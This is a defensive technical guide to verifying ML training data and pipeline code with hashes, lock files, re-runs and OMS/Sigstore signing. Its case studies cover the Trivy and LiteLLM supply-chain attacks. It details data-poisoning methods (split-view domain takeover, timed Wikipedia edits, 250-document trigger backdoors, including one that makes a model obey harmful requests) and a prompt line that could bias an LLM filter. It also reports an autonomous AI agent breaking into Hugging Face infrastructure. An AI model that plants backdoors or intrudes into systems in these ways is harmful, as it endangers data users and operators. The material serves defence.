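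lakeFS gives large stores of data a Git-like version history. Its designers wanted to avoid writing a full new snapshot when one object in a billion changes, so lakeFS uses a two-layer Merkle tree and reuses the parts that stay the same. The developers saw 5–20% of the data change in a day. With 20 commits (saved versions) a day, that is at most about 1% per commit, and lakeFS accordingly expects each one to reuse at least 99% of the previous version's blocks. This suits datasets that grow a little at a time. However, the data itself sits in a separate object store, while lakeFS manages pointers to it. Somebody with direct write access to that store could replace an object without changing the tree. To detect that, the team has to hash the object itself.

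Hugging Face keeps datasets in Git repositories, where a large file appears as a short pointer containing its SHA-256 hash. Users can request an exact version by its commit identifier, which is safer than requesting the latest. The identifier normally relies on SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have produced collisions. Git uses a hardened version that resists the known attacks, but according to its documentation, future attacks may have no workable fix, and the plan is to move to a 256-bit hash. The same concern applies to a manifest that a team keeps in Git.

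Croissant is the industry group MLCommons' machine-readable metadata format for describing datasets. It has a hash field for individual files, but a description can also use a name pattern to cover a group of files, such as every image in a folder, without giving a hash for each one. A program can then use the description to find the images but not to check that they are the original ones.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

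Some image datasets contain only a web address and a caption for each image. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes. Publishers leave out the images to save storage and avoid privacy and copyright problems. Each user then downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the publisher looked at them.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the delay in an attack they call split-view poisoning. MITRE lists it in ATLAS as case study AML.CS0025. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new files at the old addresses. The captions stay fixed in the published list, so the attacker controls only the images.

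At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset in the study for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. New datasets were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could have bought domains covering 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and recorded who requested files from them. Over six months, after filtering out search engines and other traffic, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only "not found" messages, so nobody received altered images.

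The researchers tested the effect on their own computers by replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and training a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In another test, it made a chosen image trigger an adult-content filter over 90% of the time. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

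Hashes would stop someone who buys an expired domain from replacing the dataset images hosted there, though the buyer could still remove them. The publisher adds the SHA-256 hash of each image to the dataset's list of image URLs, and the download program discards any image that does not match. This works only if the publisher hashed the right images. If the publisher makes the hashes years later from a fresh download, any images replaced before then will pass the check.

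A strict hash check also rejects many harmless changes, because websites often resize, compress or replace images. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files for Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, leaving a third of the original dataset. Florian Tramèr, a co-author of the study, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets about half the images might no longer match after a year.

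A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for images that look alike, would accept more of the harmless changes. It would also accept some harmful ones, because attackers can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. It is safer for the team to treat every changed image as new data from an unknown source, and either examine it or drop it. After the first download, the team should keep its own copy and manifest so that later training runs don't depend on the websites.

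Carlini and colleagues contacted all the maintainers, and six datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes: the two Conceptual Captions datasets and four from LAION. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the downloads they saw, but users have to turn it on. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes when the researchers revised it.

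Publishing hashes does not guarantee that anyone checks them. Two older collections of face images, PubFig and FaceScrub, were published with hashes. For each collection, Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts and found only one that could check the hashes.

### Poison that arrives before the reference value

Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, which hash comparison cannot detect because it poisons the data before the team approves it. Many text datasets use the copies of Wikipedia that its operators publish twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given page and insert false text shortly before. Editors may remove the text within minutes, but it stays in the published copy. By a conservative estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's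 articles in this way, although limits on editing would probably prevent an attack that large.

Malicious edits have to be kept out of a Wikipedia copy before it is hashed. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect an estimated 89.5% of them from a randomly timed edit. It could also hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would cut vandalism in the copy to a fifth of what would remain after a five-minute delay.

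An attacker may need very little poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

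The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. They trained an existing model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

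Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. Another backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Even so, a team cannot assume that a few hundred bad records will have no effect in a dataset of millions.

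Content screening examines what the data contains in order to find such records before approval. It can use simple rules, statistical tests, another AI model or human reviewers. Anthropic points out that the defender has an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect them with any method available. The documents in this experiment would be fairly easy to find because hundreds of random word fragments look unlike normal text.

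A more careful attacker would write documents that look ordinary. Flipped labels are also hard to see, because the recording of a truck is genuine and only the category is wrong. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a particular prompt although neither appeared in its training data, so a filter searching for either would have found nothing.

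Screening also has to work at scale. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In the example's 1,000,000 records, it would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned records and about 10,000 clean ones, so roughly one flagged record in 45 would be poisoned. The 25 poisoned records it missed would be well below the 100 that failed in the experiment, but the attacker could plant more. If the filter still caught 90%, the attacker would have to plant 2,500 to get 250 past it. That would be hard for someone who has to place each document on a website that the team will download, but fairly easy for someone who controls a large website.

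The team should screen the data before recording the reference values, so that the manifest describes the version that passed. Record-level hashes remain useful if somebody identifies a poisoned document months later, because the team can search for its hash in the manifest of every dataset version and find out which models trained on it. The search finds only exact copies, so if an attacker varied each document slightly, the team will have to search by content instead.

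## Checking that the transformation logic has not changed

Suppose 250 of the example's 1,000,000 raw records come from a website that the attacker controls. The approved filter gives each record a quality score and drops all 250, because it keeps a record only if this condition is true:

`score(r) >= 0.5`

The attacker changes the line to:

`score(r) >= 0.5 or r["site"] == "example.org"`

The altered filter lets the 250 records through. Every hash check on the data still passes, as it did when the attacker added a line to the labelling code. The record count is little help in detecting the change either. If the approved filter would have kept 800,000 records, the altered one keeps 800,250.

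An output hash identifies whatever file the step wrote, and nobody can know the hash of the correct output until the correct code has run. Checking that the step wrote its data faithfully doesn't solve this. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a system that finds lost or duplicated rows by comparing a published dataset with the data its producer declared. But if the altered filter supplies the declaration, the declaration will include the 250 records and the comparison won't flag them.

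The team can detect the extra condition by verifying everything that determines the step's behaviour before the step runs, or by running the approved code again elsewhere and comparing the outputs.

### Code and settings

Most teams keep scripts in Git, which computes each commit's identifier from the files, the commit's metadata and the previous commit. Committing the filter with the added condition therefore produces a new identifier. The team records the identifier of the commit that reviewers approved, and the pipeline runs only that commit. Because Git normally uses SHA-1, the team should also put SHA-256 hashes of the scripts in the manifest.

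A version tag such as "v1.2" is less safe, because anyone with enough access can move it to another commit. In March 2026, attackers did this to trivy-action, a script that runs the Trivy security scanner in automated build systems. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker Aqua Security, reports that the attackers moved 76 of the script's 77 version tags to malicious commits. They copied the original authors, dates and messages, so the history looked normal. The altered script stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. GitHub, which hosts the code, displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags.

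The attackers could not give the malicious commits the old identifiers, so pipelines that named a full commit identifier still got the original trivy-action. Some were exposed anyway, because trivy-action fetches a second script, setup-trivy, whose tags the attackers had also moved. Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy*, which reproduces the project's advisory, explains that trivy-action commits from before 9 April 2025 did not pin the version of setup-trivy, so these safe commits could fetch a malicious script. The team needs to pin the versions of both its code and everything that code downloads.

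Extra files can also change what an approved script does. Python normally looks for modules in the script's own folder before its standard library. If an attacker puts a file called `json.py` in that folder, the line `import json` loads the attacker's file, but the script's hash and the commit identifier stay the same. Copying the approved commit into an empty folder before each run prevents this.

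A script's settings can come from defaults in the code, a configuration file, environment variables or the command line. Someone who adds `--min-score 0` to the scheduled command turns off the quality filter without changing any file in the repository. To detect this, the script should write out the complete list of combined settings and compare its hash with an approved value before reading any data. Values that change on every run, such as the output folder, belong in a separate list with its own rules, because including them would prevent the hash from ever matching.

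In an opinion piece for Business Today, Ranjan Pal, Alok Kumar Rai and Bodhibrata Nag describe a system that flags suspicious lung nodules on CT scans in 200 hospitals. One file sets the threshold for flagging, so a one-line change to it could cause the system to miss cancers without altering the model. They point out that this file has only one connection to the rest of the system, so ranking files by number of connections would make it look negligible. A team deciding which settings to protect first should rank them by the harm a change could do.

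### Packages and container images

A short filter script can depend on a lot of other people's code. Pal and his co-authors describe a representative AI system built from about 50 open-source projects, which together depend indirectly on about 12,000 packages.

A lock file lists every package a step needs, including those that other packages require, with the exact version and hash of each. *Secure installs*, a page in the manual for Python's standard installer, pip, warns that pip does not check for remote tampering by default. With the option `--require-hashes`, pip stops if the team's own file has no hash for a package or if a package doesn't match its hash. Hashes that the package server sends with the download do not meet this requirement, because an attacker who controls the server could change both the package and its hash.

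The pip manual also recommends adding `--only-binary :all:` to refuse source packages, which can run commands during installation. Pip 26.2 introduced `--no-require-hashes`, which makes pip check only the packages that have hashes. An attacker could add that option to the install command and then add a package without a hash, so the team should verify the command along with the lock file.

A list of version numbers, such as the output of `pip freeze`, gives weaker protection than a lock file. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, cautions that this output is not a lock file because it contains no hashes. Version numbers are reliable only if the server never replaces the file behind an existing version. Debian's copy of pip's documentation notes that PyPI prevents such replacements, but a company's private package server may not.

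A job can refer to a container image by tag or by digest. A digest is a hash of the image's content, so it always refers to the same image, but somebody can move a tag to a different one. *Images*, part of the manual for Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, explains that if a job gives both, Kubernetes uses only the digest to download the image. If a job gives only a tag and somebody moves it, some machines may run the old image while others run the new one. If the job gives the approved image's digest, it either gets that image or fails. According to the advisory that Fluid Attacks reproduces, the Trivy attack did not affect people who referred to Trivy images by digest.

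A digest doesn't cover changes made after the image starts. If the job runs `pip install` on startup or reads its script from a shared folder, an attacker can change the running code while the digest stays the same. The team should install packages when it builds the image, then run the image with its files set to read-only.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. A script that uses such models to label or filter records might well depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. The attackers appear to have uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its public repository,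 so reviewing that repository would not have revealed the attack.

LiteLLM's maintainers trace the theft of their publishing credentials to the Trivy attack five days earlier. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three contributing causes: LiteLLM's automated build used the Trivy scanner without fixing its version, all build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. As they understand it, the compromised scanner could read those passwords, which it did not need for scanning.

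FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports that version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package with pip was enough to trigger the malware. In 1.82.7, the malware ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. FutureSearch, a company that reported the attack to PyPI, noticed the attack because a mistake in the malware caused it to keep launching copies of itself until an employee's computer froze.

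The accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, FutureSearch reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, and PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. Both download counts average roughly 800 to 1,000 a minute, so the totals differ mainly because the periods differ. PyPI's figure probably deserves more weight because PyPI quarantined the packages itself. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for infection, and that window covers all three estimates.

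Whether a lock file helped depended on when the user made it and whether the installation used it:

| What the user did that day | Result |
|---|---|
| Installed from a lock file made before the attack | Protected, because the installer fetched an older version |
| Created or refreshed a lock file during the attack | Exposed, because the file could record the malicious version and its hash |
| Ran `pip install litellm` without giving a version | Exposed |
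| Installed a library that uses LiteLLM, without a lock file of their own | Exposed if the library allowed the new version, even if its developers had a lock file |
| Ran the official LiteLLM container image | Protected, because the image used fixed versions |

FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions. FutureSearch was itself infected through a tool that ignored lock files, as it recounts in *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*. A code editor started a helper program using uvx, which downloads a program's dependencies and immediately runs the program. The helper did not specify a LiteLLM version, so uvx fetched the newest one. Data teams that start small tools this way face the same risk.

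Pinning the version was enough to protect users from this attack, even without a hash. The attackers published new versions and left the old ones unchanged, so a user who specified version 1.82.6 was safe. Hashes matter when an attacker replaces the content behind an existing name, as happened with Trivy's tags.

Users of lock files are most at risk when they update, because they accept whatever versions are current. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages released within, for example, the last three days. That would have excluded both malicious versions, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so PyPI advises combining them with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities.

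A team can also compare a new package with its published source code. After the attack, LiteLLM did this for 20 earlier releases, matching each package's contents against the corresponding Git commit. The malicious versions would have failed the same comparison.

### Models, queries and notebooks

Some filters use a model, such as a small classifier that scores each record or a language model that answers a prompt like "Is this text suitable for training?" Adding "Treat text from example.org as suitable" to the prompt could have the same effect as the extra condition in the script. The team should hash the prompt, the model's weights, the tokeniser, the score threshold and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. If the model runs on the team's own machines, a change to any of these causes a mismatch.

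If another company hosts the model, the team can hash the prompt but not the model. The company may change the model without changing its name. Pal and his co-authors cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no published list of changes. A team should request a dated version if the company offers one. It can also send the same 500 test records before each run and compare the answers with saved ones. This would probably reveal a general change in behaviour, but would probably miss a hidden rule about example.org unless the test set includes records from that site.

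Similarly, a database query can return different rows from one day to the next while its text, and therefore its hash, stays the same. In `SELECT * FROM clean_records`, for example, `clean_records` may be a view, a saved query that the database runs on request, and anyone with the right permission can redefine it. The team should export and hash the definition of every view and function the query uses. It should also save the query's result as a file, because the underlying tables change and a later re-run needs the same input.

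A notebook is a document made of separate blocks of code that an analyst can run in any order. Results stay in memory between blocks, so the final dataset may depend on a block that the analyst has since edited or deleted. Notebooks also store results beside the code, so the file's hash can change after a run even if the code has not. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* also lists bundled notebooks among the ways malicious content in an AI artifact can run. For an approved pipeline, the team should convert the notebook into a plain script, whose hash changes only when the code does, and run it from top to bottom in a new process.

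### Running the code again

Verified files do not prove that those files produced the output. An attacker who controls the machine can alter the program in memory, or replace the output before the step hashes it. A signed attestation can link the code to the output, but it is only as trustworthy as the machine that made it. Re-execution is an independent check:

1. A second account, on different machines, copies the approved commit into an empty folder.
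2. It builds the environment from the lock file and the approved image digest.
3. It checks the input files against their manifest and runs the step with the approved settings.
4. It compares the hashes of the new output with those from the original run.

In the example, the approved filter drops the 250 records that the altered one kept, so the hashes differ. The second account needs separate passwords and storage from the first, or the attacker could alter both runs.

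Re-execution cannot replace the checks on code and packages, because some malicious code leaves the output unchanged. The altered Trivy script stole credentials and still produced a normal scan. Re-running a step that contained it would have given matching results and might have exposed a second set of credentials. Re-execution should therefore have no access to the network or stored credentials.

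*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), a study of 714 public pipelines built with DVC, shows one way to set up re-runs. The researchers re-ran steps that were unaffected by a code change according to the pipelines' declared dependencies, but affected according to a reference analysis. Because the code came from strangers, they blocked its access to the network and the user's home folder, let it write only to a temporary folder, and stopped each run after three minutes. Their first attempt completed too few runs to be informative because it skipped earlier steps that some stages needed and excluded deep-learning software. A team that plans to re-run a pipeline should therefore test whether it can do so while the people who built the pipeline are still available.

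Running everything twice doubles the computing cost, so a team may prefer to re-run a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records has the wrong output and the team re-runs *k* records chosen at random, the chance of including at least one wrong record is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Each random record has a chance of 1 − *f* of being unaffected, so (1 − *f*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* are. In the example, *f* is 250 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00025:

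| Records re-run | Chance of including at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% |
| 2,800 | 50% |
| 12,000 | 95% |
| 18,400 | 99% |

To reach 95%, the team needs 12,000 records, or 1.2% of the data. Suppose a labelling model takes one second per record on a processor that costs $2 an hour. Re-running all 1,000,000 records would take 278 hours and cost about $556, while the sample would take 3 hours 20 minutes and cost less than $7. But if the attacker needs only 100 records, the sample has only a 70% chance of including one of them.

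The team should pick individual records rather than whole files. Ten of the example's 1,000 files contain 10,000 records, so re-running them takes nearly as much work as re-running the 12,000-record sample. But if all 250 of the attacker's records are in one file, the team has only a 1% chance of picking that file. Picking 10,000 records individually would give a 92% chance of including at least one of the attacker's records, wherever they were.

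The arithmetic holds only if the attacker cannot predict the sample, so the team should choose it only after the original run has recorded its output hashes. Otherwise the altered code could behave correctly on the chosen records. The sample must also come from the input, because records that the altered code wrongly deleted are missing from the output. Checking that every output record has a matching input catches records that the altered code added.

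Sampling works only for steps that treat each record separately. Whether the filter drops a record as a duplicate depends on the other records, so the team has to rerun deduplication on the full dataset. This is usually practical if the filter looks only for exact duplicates, since that mostly means comparing hashes.

Researchers have tried similar spot checks on model training. *SciCheck* (2026) describes an earlier method called Proof-of-Learning, in which the trainer saves copies of the model during training and a verifier reruns some of the training between them. Later work found that a cheat can produce records that pass this check with less work than honest training takes. Because training rarely repeats exactly, the check has to accept small differences, which a forger can exploit. A check on a data step that always produces identical bytes does not need this tolerance.

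### Why honest runs can differ

Pal and his co-authors argue that a hash mismatch after re-execution "proves nothing" for a trained model, because honest runs also produce different weights. Parsing, filtering and tokenising are usually easier to repeat. To make their outputs match exactly, a team has to deal with a few common sources of variation:

| Source | What goes wrong | What the team can do |
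|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | The script picks or shuffles records differently each time | Save the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, and give each record its own seed based on its identifier |
| Parallel work | Several processes finish in a different order, and the first copy of a duplicate survives | Sort the records by identifier, and always keep the copy with the lowest one |
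| Timestamps | A file stores the time of writing, or a filter depends on today's date | Leave out the time of writing, and supply the date as a setting |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Computers round decimals, so the order of calculation affects the result | Fix the order, software and hardware, or allow a tiny difference in scores |
| Calls to language models | The same prompt gets different answers | Save the answers, or use a fixed model on the team's own machines |

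Rounding can change which records the filter keeps. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A filter that keeps records scoring above 0.6 would keep the first and drop the second. A team that allows small differences in scores should still require the same decision for every record, except those within the allowed difference of the threshold. The team can then review those exceptions, which should be few.

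The team can find out how much a step's output varies by running the same version twice before comparing it with another version. The study of DVC pipelines ran the older version of each step twice and the newer version once. If the two older runs differ, a difference in the newer run may not come from a change in the logic.

Language models are the hardest to check by re-running because a hosted model may give different answers even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how the company groups requests from different customers. Suppose that, without tampering, a re-run gives the same label 98% of the time. In a sample of 12,000 records, about 240 labels would differ by chance and about three because of the attack. A reviewer could not detect the attack from the number of differences alone, and would have to examine every one and recognise the three as wrong.

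If the pipeline saves each prompt and answer, a second run can read the saved answers instead of calling the model. This removes the variation from the rest of the step, so the output should match exactly. A match confirms that the code used the answers correctly, but an attacker could have altered them before the pipeline saved them. The team can often make the model's answers repeatable by keeping its weights, software and hardware fixed and processing the records in the same groups, and can then re-run the labelling itself.

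### Malicious code that passes review

Re-execution detects differences from the approved code, so it cannot reveal malicious code that the team approved. The team has to find such code before approving it. If reviewers accepted the condition about example.org, both runs keep the 250 records and the outputs match. The commit identifier and hashes also match because they describe the malicious version.

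In code review, another person reads a change before it takes effect. A reviewer would probably question a malicious condition in a one-line change but could miss it among 2,000 new lines. Because an attacker can split a change between a script and its configuration file, reviewers should see changes to code, configuration, prompts and lock files together.

With two-person approval, the repository blocks any change until someone other than its author approves it, so neither an attacker with one stolen password nor one dishonest employee can add the condition alone. The rule should apply to administrators too, and any edit after approval should cancel that approval. The repository also needs to identify people by their accounts, because anyone can type another person's name into a commit. Aqua Security found that the Trivy attackers had made commits under the names of two real GitHub users.

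Before approving a new version of the filter, the team can also run the old and new versions on the same input and list every record whose result differs. A change meant only to make the filter faster should produce an empty list. In the example, the list would contain 250 records from the same website, which a reviewer would notice without reading the code.

A patient attacker could name a website that has no records in the dataset yet, so the list would be empty during review. The team could guard against this by running the previous version alongside the new one for a few weeks as fresh data arrives, though this means running the filter twice.

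## Signing the reference values

Every check so far depends on the reference value being genuine. A team can keep its own manifest out of an attacker's reach, but it has no such control over a public hub, where a third party stores both the publisher's files and their hashes.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, where many teams download datasets and models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host there). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face also found no unauthorised commits or packages in its software supply chain, but cautions that this does not prove the intruder never had write access.

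Users could not confirm this by comparing their downloads with the hashes on the hub, because an intruder who replaced a file could probably have replaced its hash too. They had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation. If a publisher had signed its hashes with a key kept off the hub, its users could have checked the files themselves.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for a signed manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature file that stays separate from the files it covers, so publishers don't have to change or repackage anything. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the layers inside that file. To sign a folder, the OMS tool takes four steps:

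1. It hashes each file with SHA-256 or BLAKE2, another secure hash function.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash. The manifest follows fixed rules, so the same files always produce the same manifest, and uses in-toto, a general format for statements about software.
3. It signs the manifest and puts the manifest and signature together in an envelope. The envelope format is called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
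4. It adds the verification material, which is what a recipient needs to check the signature. This may be a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with an entry from a public log.

The recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing an IBM language model and then deleting its configuration file, which made the next check fail with a signature mismatch.

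The library built by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues can also split a large file into pieces (1 GB by default), hash each piece, and then hash the list of results (*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, 2025). The final hash differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so a team can't compare it directly with a manifest made by sha256sum.

One signature over the whole list protects better than a signature for each file. Suppose the supplier in the example signs each file separately and releases two versions of the dataset. An attacker could combine the labels from version 1 with the records from version 2. Every file would have a valid signature, although nobody had approved the combination.

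The attacker could still offer the whole of version 1, because its signature remains valid. If the supplier released version 2 to remove 250 poisoned records, someone who controlled the hub could hold back the update and keep serving version 1. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model. This is reasonable if users check the signature, but it doesn't cover withheld updates. The supplier can put a small file with the dataset's name and version number in the folder before signing it, so that the pipeline can check for the version it expects.

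### Datasets and files that the signature misses

OMS can sign datasets as well as models. Maruseac and colleagues include datasets among the artifacts that one signature can cover. The Coalition for Secure AI is more cautious and says the same approach can apply to datasets "once the software components are in place". That condition probably matters more for hubs and data-loading programs than for signing, since the tool hashes whatever files are in a folder. The supplier in the example could sign its 1,000 raw files with the same command that signs a model. *Sentry* (2025) also uses a signature format from Sigstore, the project behind the OMS tool, to authenticate datasets and models.

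A signature protects only the files on its list, and several kinds of file can be missing:

| What the signature may miss | Why | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Git's own folder, `.git` | Red Hat's instructions remove it before signing | Keep it out of the pipeline's copy, since its settings can make Git run commands |
| Templates and metadata | Publishers often add or edit them after signing | Require a signature that covers them |
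| Images behind web addresses | The folder contains only the list of addresses | Use a list that includes each image's hash |
| Files that an attacker adds | They were not there at signing | Refuse any file not on the list |

Arif and colleagues exploited the gap shown in the second row. They add that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, because they treat templates and configuration as code they can keep changing. The same habit in a data pipeline would leave the filter's exemption list unsigned.

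The Coalition for Secure AI also points out that a user who needs only some of the files can check just those. This is useful when a hub offers one model in several formats, but the program must then load only the checked files from the folder.

### Who can sign

OMS works with ordinary keys, certificates or Sigstore. The choice determines what an attacker has to steal and how the team can recover.

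The simplest arrangement is a long-lived key pair. The approver creates it once and gives the public key to every recipient. This stops an attacker who can write to the data storage but can't reach the private key, and it reveals nothing to outsiders. But if someone steals the private key, they can sign malicious files until recipients stop trusting that key. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example. A signing key kept in LiteLLM's shared build environment would have been as easy to steal as its publishing passwords.

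Storing the signing key in a hardware device that never releases it prevents copying, but an attacker who controls the attached computer may still be able to request signatures. To revoke a long-lived key, the team has to tell every recipient to reject it.

An organisation with many signers can run its own certificate authority, a service that issues certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or system. Recipients need only the authority's public key, so the organisation can add signers without contacting recipients. Anyone who receives a signature can see the signer's name in the certificate, but the organisation does not have to publish the certificate. To revoke a certificate, the authority usually adds it to a list that recipients' programs download. A program with an old copy of the list will still accept the certificate.

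Attackers who take over a certificate authority can issue certificates in anyone's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues point to the 2011 attack on DigiNotar, an authority that issued certificates for websites. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which website owners can look for certificates they did not request.

Sigstore applies the same idea to software and removes the need to keep a key:

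1. The signer's computer creates a new key pair for this signature.
2. The signer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms their identity.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the manifest and sends the signature, the certificate and the hash to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
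5. Rekor sends back a proof that the log contains the entry. The computer adds the proof to the signature file and can then delete the private key.

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, so an inclusion proof for a log of a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes. If the log's operator altered an old entry, outsiders who keep copies of earlier roots could notice.

An attacker with a stolen login can still sign a malicious file. The log gives the real owner a chance to discover the signature, but only if somebody regularly searches the log for the owner's identity. An automated job can also sign under its own identity, and then anyone who can change the job may be able to sign.

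Anyone can see in the public log who signed an artifact and when, and the signer cannot remove the entry later. If the artifact is an unreleased dataset, a competitor might learn from the entry that the project exists. Maruseac and colleagues note that OMS also supports private Sigstore installations, which keep this information inside the organisation but prevent outsiders from monitoring the log.

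The log also does not record where a user obtained the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the same signed package can appear on two registries with identical signatures. This matters little for detecting tampering, since both copies have the same content. A team that accepts files only from its own internal registry needs a separate check of where each file came from.

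Short-lived certificates mostly avoid the need to revoke keys, but their expiry does not invalidate signatures already made. A recipient's program accepts a signature if the log shows it was made while the certificate was valid. A malicious signature made during a certificate's ten-minute validity period will therefore still pass a year later, unless the team blocks that file's hash or stops accepting the signer's identity.

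Suppose an attacker gains the ability to sign on day 10 and the team finds out on day 40:

| | Long-lived key | Organisation's own authority | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The private key | A signer's key, or control of the authority | A signer's login, or control of an automated job |
| When the attacker loses access | When every recipient rejects the key | When the certificate expires or recipients learn of its revocation | When the owner recovers the account or job |
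| What outsiders can see | Nothing | Nothing, unless they receive the signature | The signer's identity, the time and the hash |
| Whether the team can separate signatures from before and after day 10 | No, because the attacker can backdate them | Only with a trusted timestamp | Yes, from the times in the log |

Sigstore works best for data that a supplier publishes openly, because recipients do not need a separate key from each supplier and the log makes recovery easier. A company that signs only internal datasets may prefer its own authority or a private Sigstore installation. A hardware key is probably enough for a small team with one approver.

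With any of these, the accounts that write data must not be able to sign it. If the filtering job in the example can also request signatures, an attacker who has the job's password can alter the 250 records and get a valid signature on the new manifest.

### Naming the expected signer

An attacker can also make valid signatures, which matters in cases like AML.CS0027, where a researcher created fake organisation accounts on Hugging Face. According to MITRE ATLAS, the researcher also showed how malware embedded in a model could give access to the victim organisation's systems. If that organisation's pipeline had accepted any valid signature, the researcher could have replaced a model, signed the replacement under another name and passed the check.

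The verifier therefore has to state whose signature it expects. In Maruseac and colleagues' example, the command for checking a Sigstore signature includes the signer's identity and the identity provider. The provider matters because two providers might confirm the same name for different people. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends deciding whether to trust the signer before checking the signature or the files. It treats each signature as a claim by an identified party, so users can withdraw their trust if the claim turns out to be false.

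The team can get the expected identity from the supplier's contract or a known contact, then store it with the pipeline's reviewed code. It should not take the identity from the download page, which an attacker may control. The rule should also be narrow, because if the pipeline accepts any email address at the supplier's domain, one stolen employee account is enough to sign a false dataset. In the example, the pipeline could require the supplier's release account to sign the raw files and the team's data lead to sign the approved manifest, and refuse either signature in place of the other.

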